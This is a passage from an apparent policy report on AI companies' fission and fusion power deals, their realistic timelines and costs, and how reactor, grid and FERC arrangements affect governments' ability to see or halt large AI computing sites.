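AI companies have also announced plans for almost 10 GW of new reactors. If built, these would add far more to the electricity supply than the contracts with existing plants, because all of a new reactor's output is additional. However, most of the 10 GW consists of options and goals that do not commit anyone to build. Most of the designs are small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 MW each and are largely factory-built. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, none operates commercially in the United States.

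### From announcement to first power

A developer has to complete roughly eight steps:

1. *Investment or option.* A technology company buys shares in the reactor builder, pays for early design work, or gets a right to buy power later. It can usually still walk away.
2. *Site.* The developer secures land with suitable geology, cooling and access to the grid.
3. *Permit application.* It submits a preliminary design and an environmental report to the NRC.
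4. *Construction permit.* The NRC agrees that the developer can safely start building that design at that site.
5. *Fuel.* The developer contracts for enriched uranium and for a factory to turn it into fuel.
6. *Construction.*
7. *Operating license.* The NRC reviews the final design and the finished plant before the operator can run it.
8. *First power.* Full output may come months later.

Some steps overlap, and a developer can instead apply for a combined license for construction and operation. With separate approvals, the developer can start building before the design is final, which saves time but leaves some risk for later. Udinmwen's headline quotes a complaint that the NRC is "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date". If the agency then finds a problem, the owner has to fix it in a plant that is already built.

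### Where the main projects stand

**Amazon and X-energy.** Amazon owns shares in X-energy, the designer of the 80 MW Xe-100 reactor. Their first joint project is Cascade, a plant near Richland, Washington, that the public power agency Energy Northwest would own. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reports that Amazon has the right to buy power from the first four reactors, or 320 MW, and that the plant could grow to 960 MW. As of November 30, 2026, the NRC had received no permit application, and nobody had announced a decision to build or a price or delivery date for the power.

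The 5 GW is a goal for 2039, although Udinmwen's article refers to a "5GW purchase deal" between the two companies. In its quarterly filing, X-energy describes the arrangements for Cascade as preliminary and dependent on Amazon's money, some of which Amazon provides only when the project meets milestones. A possible next project, 960 MW at a former coal plant in Indiana, is at an even earlier stage. X-energy and the utility American Electric Power agreed in October to evaluate it, according to World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026). It also relies on Amazon's funding, so a change of plan at Amazon could stop both projects.

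X-energy has one construction permit, which is for Dow's reactors rather than Amazon's. The NRC issued it on November 9 for four Xe-100s at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, according to the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026). Those reactors will supply Dow with electricity and steam. Amazon benefits indirectly, because the NRC has now reviewed the design once and X-energy can correct its mistakes in Texas before it builds in Washington.

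**Google and Kairos Power.** Google's project is the furthest along. Kairos is building Hermes 2, a 50 MW molten-salt-cooled reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC issued the construction permits in November 2024, and Kairos broke ground in April 2026, according to Biefeldt's *Building on the shoulders of Titans* (2026). The target for first power is 2030. Hermes 2 is the first plant under an agreement for 500 MW by 2035.

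The permits were for two small reactors that would together have produced 28 MW of electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Google, Kairos Power, TVA announce collaboration*, but Kairos now plans to get 50 MW from a single reactor. A change of that size would normally need the NRC's approval, and Kairos also needs an operating license. Kairos intends to find problems first with Hermes 1, a smaller reactor next door, but reported in April that it was still at the foundation stage.

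The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, buys the electricity from Hermes 2, and Google receives the right to count it as clean power. According to Newsio (2025), Google and Kairos carry the financial risk of building a first-of-a-kind plant so that TVA's customers do not have to. Google's commitment is stronger than Amazon's option, though it covers much less power.

**Meta, TerraPower and Oklo.** In January 2026 Meta announced that it would help fund two TerraPower reactors with a combined output of 690 MW, which could start in 2032. It also gained rights to 2.1 GW of power from six more reactors by 2035. TerraPower already has a construction permit, but it is for a plant in Wyoming that will serve a utility. Meta also agreed to pay in advance for power from a 1.2 GW group of Oklo reactors in Pike County, Ohio. Oklo hoped to start the first in 2030 and finish the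 last in 2034. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's first application, for a reactor in Idaho, because the company had not supplied enough safety information.

| Project | Output | Step reached | Target for first power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | Groundbreaking, April 2026 | 2030 | Biefeldt |
| Amazon, Cascade | 320–960 MW | Site, no application by November 30, 2026 | Not disclosed | Voltgrid News |
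| Amazon, Indiana | 960 MW | Evaluation of a site, October 2026 | Not disclosed | World Nuclear News |
| Meta, TerraPower | 690 MW, plus rights to 2,100 MW | Funding agreement, January 2026 | 2032–2035 | Meta's announcement |
| Meta, Oklo | 1,200 MW | Site and funding agreement, January 2026 | 2030–2034 | Meta's announcement |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have no publicly known contract of this kind with a builder of fission reactors. SpaceX appears to be choosing equipment it can get sooner. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026) describes a state air-permit request for SpaceX's site in south Texas. The request is not an order either, and SpaceX has disclosed no value or delivery schedule.

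### Why new reactors run late

Building the first plant of any design reveals problems that nobody found on paper. Ontario Power Generation is building a 300 MW reactor, designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, at Darlington in Canada. On November 11, 2026, it said that the plant would miss its October 2030 target and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget. Joule Post's *BWXT Finishes C$80 Million Cambridge Expansion as Darlington SMR Slips Past 2030* (2026) reports that the utility blamed unfinished engineering. A factory that will make parts for the reactor was ready the next day, so manufacturing capacity was not the obstacle. The utility will not publish a new date or cost until at least mid-2027.

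TVA plans to build the same design in Tennessee. The NRC reviewed its application in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to TechSpot's *The US just cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority*. The two projects suggest that licensing is no longer the slowest step, at least for a design that resembles existing reactors.

#### Fuel

Today's large reactors use uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235. The Xe-100, like the TerraPower, Oklo and Kairos designs, needs high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is 5% to 20% uranium-235. X-energy's fuel goes up to 15.5%, and Kairos plans to use 19.74%, according to Power Magazine. Richer fuel allows a smaller core that runs longer, but few plants can make it. Russia was the main commercial supplier until it invaded Ukraine, and in 2022 TerraPower delayed its Wyoming plant by at least two years because it had lost that source.

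X-energy then has to turn the uranium into fuel. Each reactor holds more than 200,000 graphite balls, and each ball contains about 18,000 coated grains of uranium. In September, the company finished the outer structure of its first fuel factory, in Oak Ridge. The factory will be able to supply 11 reactors. Dow's plant needs four and the first stage of Cascade another four, which would leave enough for three of the 12 reactors in Indiana. Amazon's 5 GW goal would take about 63 reactors, so X-energy would need nearly six factories of this size. It would also need enrichment companies to get modified licenses and expand.

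Developers cannot blame fuel for everything. The Darlington reactor uses ordinary fuel and is late anyway.

#### Cost

The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt for about 2.2 GW of capacity. The owners of a similar pair in South Carolina spent about $9 billion before abandoning the project in 2017.

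Small reactors are supposed to avoid such overruns because workers can repeat the same job in a factory. But a small reactor loses economies of scale, since it needs its own control room, security and foundations for much less output. Darlington's original budget works out at C$25,700 per kilowatt, though that includes systems that later reactors at the site will share. The cost of a planned small-reactor plant for a group of utilities in Utah had reached about $20,000 per kilowatt when they cancelled it in 2023. Repetition may lower costs, but somebody has to pay for the early plants first.

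AI companies can afford that better than most customers. Suppose a reactor costs as much per kilowatt as Vogtle, its owner has to recover 8% of that cost each year, and fuel and staff add $30 per megawatt-hour. Its electricity would cost about $185 per megawatt-hour, compared with $83 in Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data center. The higher price would raise the data center's total annual cost by 8 or 9%. A utility with household customers could hardly accept such a price, which explains why reactor builders want technology companies as partners. Timing is the more serious problem for the companies, because they need power years before these plants can deliver it.

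### What could run by 2030 and 2035

The announcements give this total:

- Amazon and X-energy: 5 GW
- Meta and TerraPower: 2.8 GW
- Meta and Oklo: 1.2 GW
- Google and Kairos: 0.5 GW
- Total: 9.5 GW

Only Hermes 2 is known to have a construction permit, and it accounts for 0.05 GW, or about half of one percent of the total. For Meta's projects to have permits too, the NRC would have had to approve them in under eleven months, less time than its TVA review took.

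The permit is a good test for 2030, because nobody is likely to license and build a new type of reactor in four years. The AI companies' orders will therefore provide between zero and 50 MW by the end of 2030. At full output, 50 MW is about 0.05% of the data center capacity that the IEA expects in the United States.

The test is too strict for 2035. If Energy Northwest applied for Cascade's permit in mid-2027, the NRC took 18 months, and construction and the operating license took five years, the plant would start at the end of 2033. A two-year delay would move that to the end of 2035. Adding Cascade's first 320 MW and Meta's first two TerraPower reactors to Hermes 2 gives 1.06 GW. One or two Oklo reactors would add only about 75 MW each. If every company met its own dates and Cascade's first stage also opened, the total would be about 4.8 GW.

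A reasonable central estimate is about 1 GW by 2035, though the actual figure could be much lower or higher. That is only slightly more than the 890 MW that Google's contract with Constellation should add at 11 old reactors by 2032.

Optimists can point to the three power reactor projects of new designs that the NRC approved in 2026: TerraPower's in Wyoming, TVA's in Tennessee and Dow's in Texas. With Hermes 2, they total about 1 GW, and all could be running by 2035. China has run a reactor of the same general type as the Xe-100 since 2021, so the physics is not in doubt. TVA's grid also serves data centers, so its reactor could help AI companies that never signed a contract for it.

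Skeptics can cite the same Chinese plant, which took nine years to go from the start of construction in 2012 to grid connection, even though China builds reactors faster than any other country. Darlington had an experienced owner, ordinary fuel, a license and a site with working reactors, and it still fell behind schedule. The skeptics have the better evidence on dates, because Darlington's delay has already happened, while permits only suggest future progress.

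### What net energy gain means in fusion

Fission reactors split heavy atoms, while fusion joins light ones, usually the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Making and holding the plasma takes a lot of energy. No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

People use "net energy" for two very different achievements. One is *scientific gain*, written Q, which is the energy from fusion divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. A Q above 1 means the reaction released more energy than the fuel received. According to EnergyTech's *150 Million Degrees of Potential*, the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory, is one of the few places to have achieved this. In April 2025 its lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6, so Q was about 4.

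*Net electricity* means that the whole plant produces more electricity than it uses. The facility's lasers draw about 300 megajoules for each shot. A power station that turned 40% of the 8.6 megajoules into electricity would recover about 3.4 megajoules, or around 1% of what the lasers used.

A simple formula connects the two. If η is the share of energy that survives the whole path from electricity to plasma and back to electricity, a machine breaks even when

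(Q + 1) × η = 1.

If plasma heating and the steam turbine are each 40% efficient, η is 0.16 and Q must exceed 5.25 before the plant has any electricity to sell. Pumps, magnets and cooling raise the required Q further.

To serve as a power plant, a machine that passes this test must also run for months at a time instead of a few seconds. When deuterium and tritium fuse, neutrons carry away 80% of the energy and damage the walls, so the plant needs materials that last and a way to replace them by remote control. Tritium is also so scarce that the plant must make its own.

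### Microsoft's contract with Helion

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 50 MW from Helion, a company near Seattle, with the first power due by 2028. Helion is building the plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. In July 2025 the company said it was on track to meet that date (Helion, 2025).

Helion has since weakened its promise. Its website now refers to "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the term. "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028," a Helion director said at a conference (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). She said the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations" by the end of that year. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. The new target for full power is the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants*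 (2026). At full power, Orion would cover only about 5 or 6% of the demand of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site.

Helion's design avoids the steam turbine. It forms two rings of plasma, fires them together and squeezes them with magnets. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils, which returns energy to the machine. If this works with an η of 0.9, Q has to exceed only 0.11, but with an η of 0.6, Q has to exceed 0.67. The design therefore depends on recovering nearly all the energy that Helion puts in. It also needs a different fuel, deuterium and helium-3, which has to be hotter but releases most of its energy as charged particles that a magnetic field can slow down.

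The latest measurements come from Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype. Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees Celsius and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium, both firsts for a private company. An outside plasma physicist who reviewed the data confirmed seeing evidence of both. But Helion does not plan to use this fuel commercially, and it did not report net electricity. It originally expected Polaris to show net electricity as soon as 2024. It now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion says it changed the wording because "net electricity" lacked a clear definition.

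In a 2026 paper, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. In another, Karl Lackner found that, contrary to Helion's assumption, the fuel's ions probably would not stay much hotter than its electrons. Hot electrons radiate energy away before the coils can recover it. Helion replies that its circuits recover more energy than older estimates suggest and that each pulse ends before the ions cool. Measurements of Q and of recovered energy from Polaris would do much to settle the dispute. As of June 2026, Helion had published no peer-reviewed paper demonstrating how its reactor works, according to *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* (Paleja, 2026).

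Helion's best advantage on timing is lighter regulation. The NRC treats fusion machines more like particle accelerators than reactors, so Helion needed only licenses from Washington State's health department, which it received by June. It has also built seven prototypes since 2013, which is quick for fusion. A grid connection in 2028 is plausible. To supply useful amounts of power by 2030, Helion would have to solve in four years what it had hoped to show by 2024.

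### Google's contract with Commonwealth Fusion Systems

In June 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, half the output of ARC, a plant the company plans to build in Virginia in the early 2030s. Commonwealth uses a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that physicists have studied for decades. Its new superconducting magnets are stronger, so a much smaller machine can hold the plasma. In 2021 a full-size test magnet reached 20 tesla, the field the design needs.

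That result shows that the magnet works, but it does not demonstrate fusion. Commonwealth is still assembling SPARC, the machine in Massachusetts that should reach a Q above 1, and said in January 2026 that it planned to switch it on in 2027. ARC would then have to produce net electricity, which SPARC will not attempt. Commonwealth's forecast is easier to believe than Helion's because it relies on more conventional physics and sets later dates. Still, opening ARC in the early 2030s would leave only a few years to learn from SPARC and build the plant.

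Both contracts together come to 250 MW. A careful planner would count none of it before 2030, and little or none by 2035.

### Who owns shares in the energy companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested in both fission and fusion. He became chair of Helion, a fusion company, in 2015 and put $375 million into it in 2021. In June 2026 investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion. He also chaired Oklo, a fission company that went public in 2024 by merging with a company he had set up for such a merger.

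The alleged conflict is that Altman could gain personally if OpenAI bought power from Helion or Oklo. The Wall Street Journal raised it in June 2024, when it reported that OpenAI and Helion were discussing a large purchase. OpenAI answered that Altman had been open about his investments and had withdrawn from the Helion talks. He left Oklo's board in April 2025 so that the company could pursue deals with AI companies, including OpenAI. In March 2026, he said he was stepping down as Helion's chair because Helion and OpenAI were exploring a partnership, although Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) still described him as chair in June. Axios reported in March that the talks concerned 5 GW by 2030, a hundred times Orion's planned output.

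By withdrawing from the talks, Altman avoids negotiating for both sides, which was the most obvious problem. But leaving the board does not end his financial interest in Helion, and he still helps decide how much electricity OpenAI says it will need. A large order from OpenAI could raise Helion's value long before Helion delivers any power.

Companies have similar ties. Amazon owns part of X-energy, Google has invested in Commonwealth, and the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both Commonwealth and TerraPower. It is not improper for a customer to finance a supplier that could not otherwise build, but an order from a shareholder is weaker evidence that a technology is ready than one from an independent buyer. Dow's decision on whether to start building in Texas will therefore be better evidence about the Xe-100 than Amazon's 5 GW goal, even though the federal government is paying part of Dow's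 costs.

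## Deciding whether nuclear supply makes computing easier to oversee

Governments regulate reactors more closely than almost any other machine. This may make a data center that depends on one easier to oversee, depending mainly on how the two are connected.

### Three ways to connect a reactor and a data center

Under most of the AI companies' nuclear contracts, the reactor feeds the grid and the data center draws power from the grid like any other large customer. The local utility meters the data center and can physically disconnect it, but the reactor's owner can't. If the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant shut down, Amazon's data centers would keep running on electricity from other plants. The contract therefore gives a regulator no new way to stop the computing, and the utility already has data on how much power the site uses.

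A data center co-located with a reactor and backed up by the grid connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. The plant's owner can measure the data center's load and switch the data center off. A grid operator may see only that less power is reaching the grid. If a 1,000 MW reactor sends out 700 MW, it could be supplying a 300 MW data center or running at reduced power, and the grid operator needs a separate meter to know which. The grid operator can cut the backup supply, but the reactor can keep powering the computers.

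Engineers call a site with no grid link "islanded". No utility or grid operator is involved, so only the companies on the site can see the load or switch it off. An islanded site is also hard to build because it needs another source of power while the reactor refuels, and batteries to absorb the rapid swings in AI computing's power demand. NRC rules require today's large reactors to have outside power lines for their safety systems, so an islanded site would probably use a new reactor design.

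| Arrangement | Who can see the load | Who can limit it | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the grid | Utility and grid operator | Utility, through its connection terms | Utility, or grid operator in an emergency |
| Beside the reactor, with grid backup | Plant owner, and grid operator if there is a separate meter | Plant owner; grid operator for the backup only | Plant owner; grid operator for the backup only |
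| No grid link | Companies on the site | Companies on the site | Companies on the site; the NRC can shut the reactor, but only on nuclear grounds |

### The Susquehanna dispute

Amazon's data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania started with the second arrangement and is moving to the first. The plant has two reactors with a combined output of 2,520 MW. Its majority owner, Talen Energy, developed the campus and connected it directly to the plant. World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* reports that Talen then sold Amazon the campus, which had a potential capacity of 960 MW. About 200 MW of that capacity was tied to a cryptocurrency mine. A power meter would have recorded the mine's load in megawatts, just as it would record AI's.

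According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), the commission accepted an agreement in 2023 that let Talen connect up to 150 MW of data center load behind each of two reactors, 300 MW in total, if protective equipment kept the campus from drawing on the grid. That November one reactor went offline, and the campus took power from the grid for several hours instead of switching to the other reactor. Talen paid for the electricity and installed more equipment.

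In June 2024 PJM, the regional grid operator, asked FERC to approve an amended connection agreement that raised the limit to 480 MW. PJM had calculated that this limit would not materially affect the grid, but a higher one would require upgrades. Two utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected. They argued that the campus would rely on the grid without paying for it, costing other customers up to $140 million a year. Talen answered that this figure was simply what the local utility, PPL, would have charged to deliver power to a customer of that size, and that PPL had built nothing for the campus.

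Exelon and AEP also said it was unclear whether PJM could see the load. The amended agreement did include metering for the campus, and it required Talen to have further additions studied. PJM said it wanted the study requirement in writing because some other plant owners believed they could add a data center without telling PJM. If owners acted on that belief, a regulator searching grid records could miss their data centers.

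FERC rejected the agreement on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. A grid operator that wants special terms for one connection must show that something unusual about that connection makes them necessary. FERC found that PJM had not shown this, because PJM had taken much of the text from its own general guidance on co-location and other plant owners wanted similar deals. FERC did not decide whether the arrangement was unsafe or unfair, and the earlier 300 MW limit stayed in force.

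The chairman, Willie Phillips, called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He would have accepted the agreement and required regular public reports on how it worked. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, wrote that the arrangement might be lawful but that PJM had not proved it. FERC upheld its decision in April 2025, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025). FERC lists a challenge by Talen's subsidiary in a federal appeals court.

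Talen and Amazon then restructured the deal so that the power would travel over the grid. In June 2025, Talen Energy (2025) announced that Amazon would buy up to 1,920 MW through 2042, reaching the full amount no later than 2032. Talen sells the electricity and PPL delivers it, either to the campus or to Amazon's other sites in Pennsylvania. The existing 300 MW was due to move onto the grid in spring 2026. According to Utility Dive, Talen said the new arrangement did not need FERC's approval.

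FERC had refused an extra 180 MW of direct supply, and Amazon ended up with a contract for twice the 960 MW that the campus could use. The case was about reliability and who pays for the grid, so FERC had no reason to ask what the campus would compute. Still, moving the campus onto the grid makes it easier to oversee, because PPL can meter all of the load and disconnect it. Under the direct connection, the reactors could have kept the campus running.

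### FERC's December 2025 order to PJM

The refusal left other developers without clear rules. In its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, issued on December 18, 2025, FERC found that PJM's tariff, the rulebook for its rates and services, was unlawful because it did not explain how a data center could connect beside a power plant. More than 67 million people live in PJM's territory, so the order affects a large part of the American industry.

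The standard option is network service. The customer may draw its full demand at any time, and PJM plans power lines and buys generating capacity to match. FERC kept that option for co-located data centers and added three new services:

- *Interim non-firm service* is for a data center that has requested network service and is waiting for grid upgrades. PJM can interrupt it before customers with firm service, and the data center pays nothing for generating capacity in the meantime.
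- *Firm contract demand* gives the data center a right to a fixed number of megawatts and no more. PJM plans only for that amount and charges a penalty if the site exceeds it.
- *Non-firm contract demand* lets the data center reserve grid power for anywhere from an hour to a month when there is room on the lines, for example while the reactor refuels. PJM can cut it off in an emergency. A site that expects to draw nothing reserves zero.

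Suppose a 1,000 MW data center normally gets all its power from the reactor next door and buys 200 MW of firm contract demand. If the reactor trips, protective equipment must hold the data center's draw on the grid to 200 MW. The operator has to run the other 800 MW of computing on its own generators or let it stop. PJM avoids building lines to supply the full 1,000 MW, which the site would rarely draw from the grid.

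All co-located data centers must also pay for the second-by-second balancing of the grid and for the plants that can restart it after a blackout, with both charges based on their full demand. FERC reasoned that a site connected to the grid benefits from both services even when it draws no power from the grid.

The order should make co-located sites easier to see. To use either contract-demand service, a data center must have its own meter, separate from the power plant's. The plant's owner must name a customer that takes responsibility for the grid service. An existing plant cannot start supplying the site until PJM has studied the change and any upgrades are in place. An owner can no longer plausibly claim that it may add a data center without telling PJM.

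PJM gains less power to stop the computing than to cut a data center's grid supply. FERC notes that a data center on the interim service may be able to keep taking electricity from the neighboring plant after PJM curtails its grid supply. That is sensible for reliability, because curtailment relieves the grid whether or not the chips keep running, but it makes curtailment nearly useless for halting a training run.

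#### Behind-the-meter plants

FERC also changed the rules for generators on a customer's own side of the meter. Previously, the customer's electricity supplier could subtract the generator's output from the customer's demand when PJM calculated the supplier's charges. A factory that used 100 MW and generated 80 MW at the annual peak counted as a 20 MW customer. But PJM still had to serve the full 100 MW if the generator failed, and it had not planned for that.

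FERC told PJM to set a size limit above which suppliers can no longer subtract the output. It mentioned 10 MW and 20 MW as reference points but did not specify a figure. Existing users got three years to adjust, and those with contracts written for such an arrangement can keep the old terms until the contracts end.

In June 2026 FERC required PJM to base the limit on the customer's load rather than the generator's capacity, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC also opened the new services to customers with behind-the-meter plants. Commissioner Judy Chang worried that sites buying little or no grid service would leave other customers to pay for the lines. FERC postponed a decision on charging such sites extra.

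#### The limits of federal authority

The states still decide who may sell electricity to a data center and where power plants can go, which limits what PJM can do with its new information. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to curtail large customers that had no matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state powers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM then proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

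FERC's authority over all these arrangements depends on a connection to the interstate grid. A reactor and data center without one would fall largely outside FERC's authority, and the NRC would be the main federal agency regulating their power supply.

### What a nuclear license covers

An NRC license covers the reactor's design and operation, the training of its operators, emergency plans, protection against sabotage and theft, and the handling of fuel and waste. The owner must also show that it can pay to run and eventually dismantle the plant, and that it is not controlled by a foreign company or government. NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating nuclear power plant. None of this requires the owner to report what its customers do with the electricity.

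One possible license condition would let a reactor supply only data centers that report their largest training runs. The best legal argument for it starts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allows the NRC to set requirements that protect health, reduce danger to life and property, or promote "the common defense and security". Under this argument, if advanced AI threatens national security, the NRC could refuse to let a reactor power it without supervision.

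Courts have read the agency's powers more narrowly. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court explained that Congress had used the security language mainly to keep nuclear materials and secrets out of the wrong hands. A year later, in *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, another court held that the NRC's predecessor had no authority over the warm water that a reactor would discharge into a river. Congress had to pass a new environmental law before the agency would consider such effects. If the agency's powers did not cover a reactor's own warm water, they almost certainly do not cover a customer's software. The Supreme Court has also become more skeptical of agencies that find major new powers in old statutes.

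Congress could change this, and there is a precedent. For decades the NRC could attach antitrust conditions to a reactor license, such as requiring the owner to give smaller utilities access to its power lines. These conditions had nothing to do with radiation, but they were lawful because Congress had specifically authorized them. Congress ended antitrust review for new applications in 2005.

A Congress willing to regulate AI would have little reason to do it through reactor licenses, because a law that applied directly to data centers would also cover those that run on gas or grid power, which will be nearly all of them for years.

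The NRC can regulate a data center's physical effects on the plant. If a neighboring site could cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts in seconds and trip the reactor, the agency can require equipment or operating limits to prevent that. The agency may therefore receive detailed information about the load, but it would be concerned with how quickly the power changes rather than which program caused the change.

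### Does a reactor help or hinder oversight?

Nuclear supply could make computing easier to oversee because nobody can build a reactor quickly or secretly. The developer normally files its plans with a public agency, names the site, and waits years for approval and construction. On the timetable estimated earlier for Amazon's Cascade plant, a regulator would have more than six years' notice between the permit application and first power. The reactor can't be moved afterward, and the site will have guards, fences and controlled access. If a government wanted to station AI inspectors at a few very large sites, those with reactors would be convenient places to start.

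A nuclear application gives regulators notice of the reactor, but a data center takes far less time to build, so the company may not yet have decided what chips to install, or for whom, when it files. Satellite images and grid applications already reveal most large data centers, so a nuclear filing adds little to what a diligent regulator could know.

A dedicated reactor can also remove a public body's say over a project, because a project with no grid link would not need PJM's approval. In August 2026 PJM dropped a 750 MW Virginia project that includes Oklo reactors from its current round of connection studies. PJM said Oklo had never shown that the project could stay connected through a sudden drop in grid voltage (Howland, 2026, *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). FERC refused to reinstate the project, and Oklo said that missing the round would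 delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*).

Shutting down the reactor would also be a poor way to stop the computing. The NRC can order an immediate shutdown, but only for reasons within its authority. The core keeps producing heat for days afterward and needs cooling. A site built to keep computing through refueling would have other generators ready, so the chips might not stop.

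New reactors will come too late to matter this decade, since the AI companies' orders should provide at most 50 MW by the end of 2030. Over the next few years, the nuclear supply that matters will come from existing plants, mostly over the grid, and grid delivery changes almost nothing about oversight. A data center co-located with a plant under PJM's new rules is reasonably visible but harder to interrupt than an ordinary grid customer. A data center powered by an islanded reactor, with no grid connection, would be the worst of the three for a government that wanted to see or stop the computing.

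### Faster licensing and its critics

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear power. One gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and requires it to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. It also calls for the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk. Another order directs the Department of Energy to approve test reactors outside its national laboratories. A third directs the department to use its own authority to approve reactors that power AI at its sites, with the first running within 30 months. The last sets goals for 2030, including ten large reactors under construction.

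A reactor that the department approves under its own authority may not need an NRC license. In that case, the public would lose the NRC's detailed filings and hearings, which weakens the argument that nuclear projects are visible years ahead.

After the orders, Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and in August the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for its test reactor program. The NRC's approvals of new designs, including the quick one for TVA, came in 2026. The orders don't fully explain these approvals, because Congress had already passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, which told the NRC to work faster.

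The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attacked the policy in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argued that the government and industry were using AI's demand for power, and the idea of a race with China, to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. It objected to loosening radiation standards, bypassing the independent regulator on approvals, and using AI to speed up licensing paperwork.

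In the order on the NRC, the government answers that the agency has licensed very few reactors since 1978 and tries to protect people from remote risks without weighing the harm of having less nuclear power. The industry adds that many rules were designed for large, older reactors. A small reactor that holds less fuel and cools itself without pumps may not need the same emergency zones or staffing.

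The industry has a fair point about old rules, and a quick review is not necessarily careless. TVA's design, for example, resembles reactors that the NRC already knows well. AI Now's criticism is stronger where the Department of Energy replaces the NRC. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted reactors and judged their safety, and the new route partly restores that conflict. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety and security rules for the test reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public.

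AI's urgent need for power is also a weak reason to relax safety reviews. The Darlington reactor in Canada already had its license when unfinished engineering delayed it past 2030. Faster approval would not have prevented that delay, and it cannot bring many new American reactors into service soon enough to relieve AI companies' current shortage of grid connections.

### Nuclear safeguards as a model for AI inspection

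People who propose international inspections of AI often point to nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their material and facilities, and inspectors count the material, seal containers and review camera footage. Part of this could work for AI, because advanced chips come from a small number of factories and inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and compare them with its records. But safeguards mainly track material, while an AI agreement would have to check how people use the chips. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A company, however, could switch a cluster of chips from a permitted task to a forbidden one in minutes without moving anything, then copy the resulting model elsewhere. Undeclared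 sites are a problem for both systems. Iraq declared some facilities but hid a weapons program from inspectors until 1991, and countries later agreed to give the agency wider access. Safeguards are therefore a useful model for chip inventories and site visits, but offer little help with verifying what the chips compute. They also give no reason to treat nuclear-powered data centers differently, because an inspector who checks a reactor's fuel learns nothing about the computers it powers.

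## Finding who can refuse, delay or interrupt a data center's supply

Reactor licenses give governments little say over computing, but a large data center needs many other approvals. City councils, state commissions, utilities, grid operators and federal agencies can each withhold at least one. They hold these powers to protect reliability, control costs, limit pollution and manage land use. Under current law, none of them can reject a data center because its AI might be dangerous, and an agency that tried would probably lose in court.

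### The approvals a large US site needs

The details vary by state, but a site that needs hundreds of megawatts usually needs most of these:

| Approval | Who grants it | Lawful grounds for refusal or delay | Needed if the site generates all its own power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Noise, traffic, water, conflict with the local plan | Yes |
| Utility service | Utility, on terms the state commission approves | Too little capacity, or a customer who won't pay the deposits | No |
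| Grid connection and transmission service | Owner of the lines, often with the grid operator | Overloaded lines, unstable voltage | No |
| New transmission line | State commission or siting board, and federal agencies on federal land | Lack of need, cost, route, environmental harm | No |
| Gas pipeline | FERC if interstate, otherwise the state | Lack of need, safety, environmental harm | Yes, if it burns gas |
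| Air permit | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Emissions above legal limits | Yes, usually a stricter one |
| Power plant approval | State commission or siting board, in many states | Lack of need, location, environmental harm | Yes, in those states |

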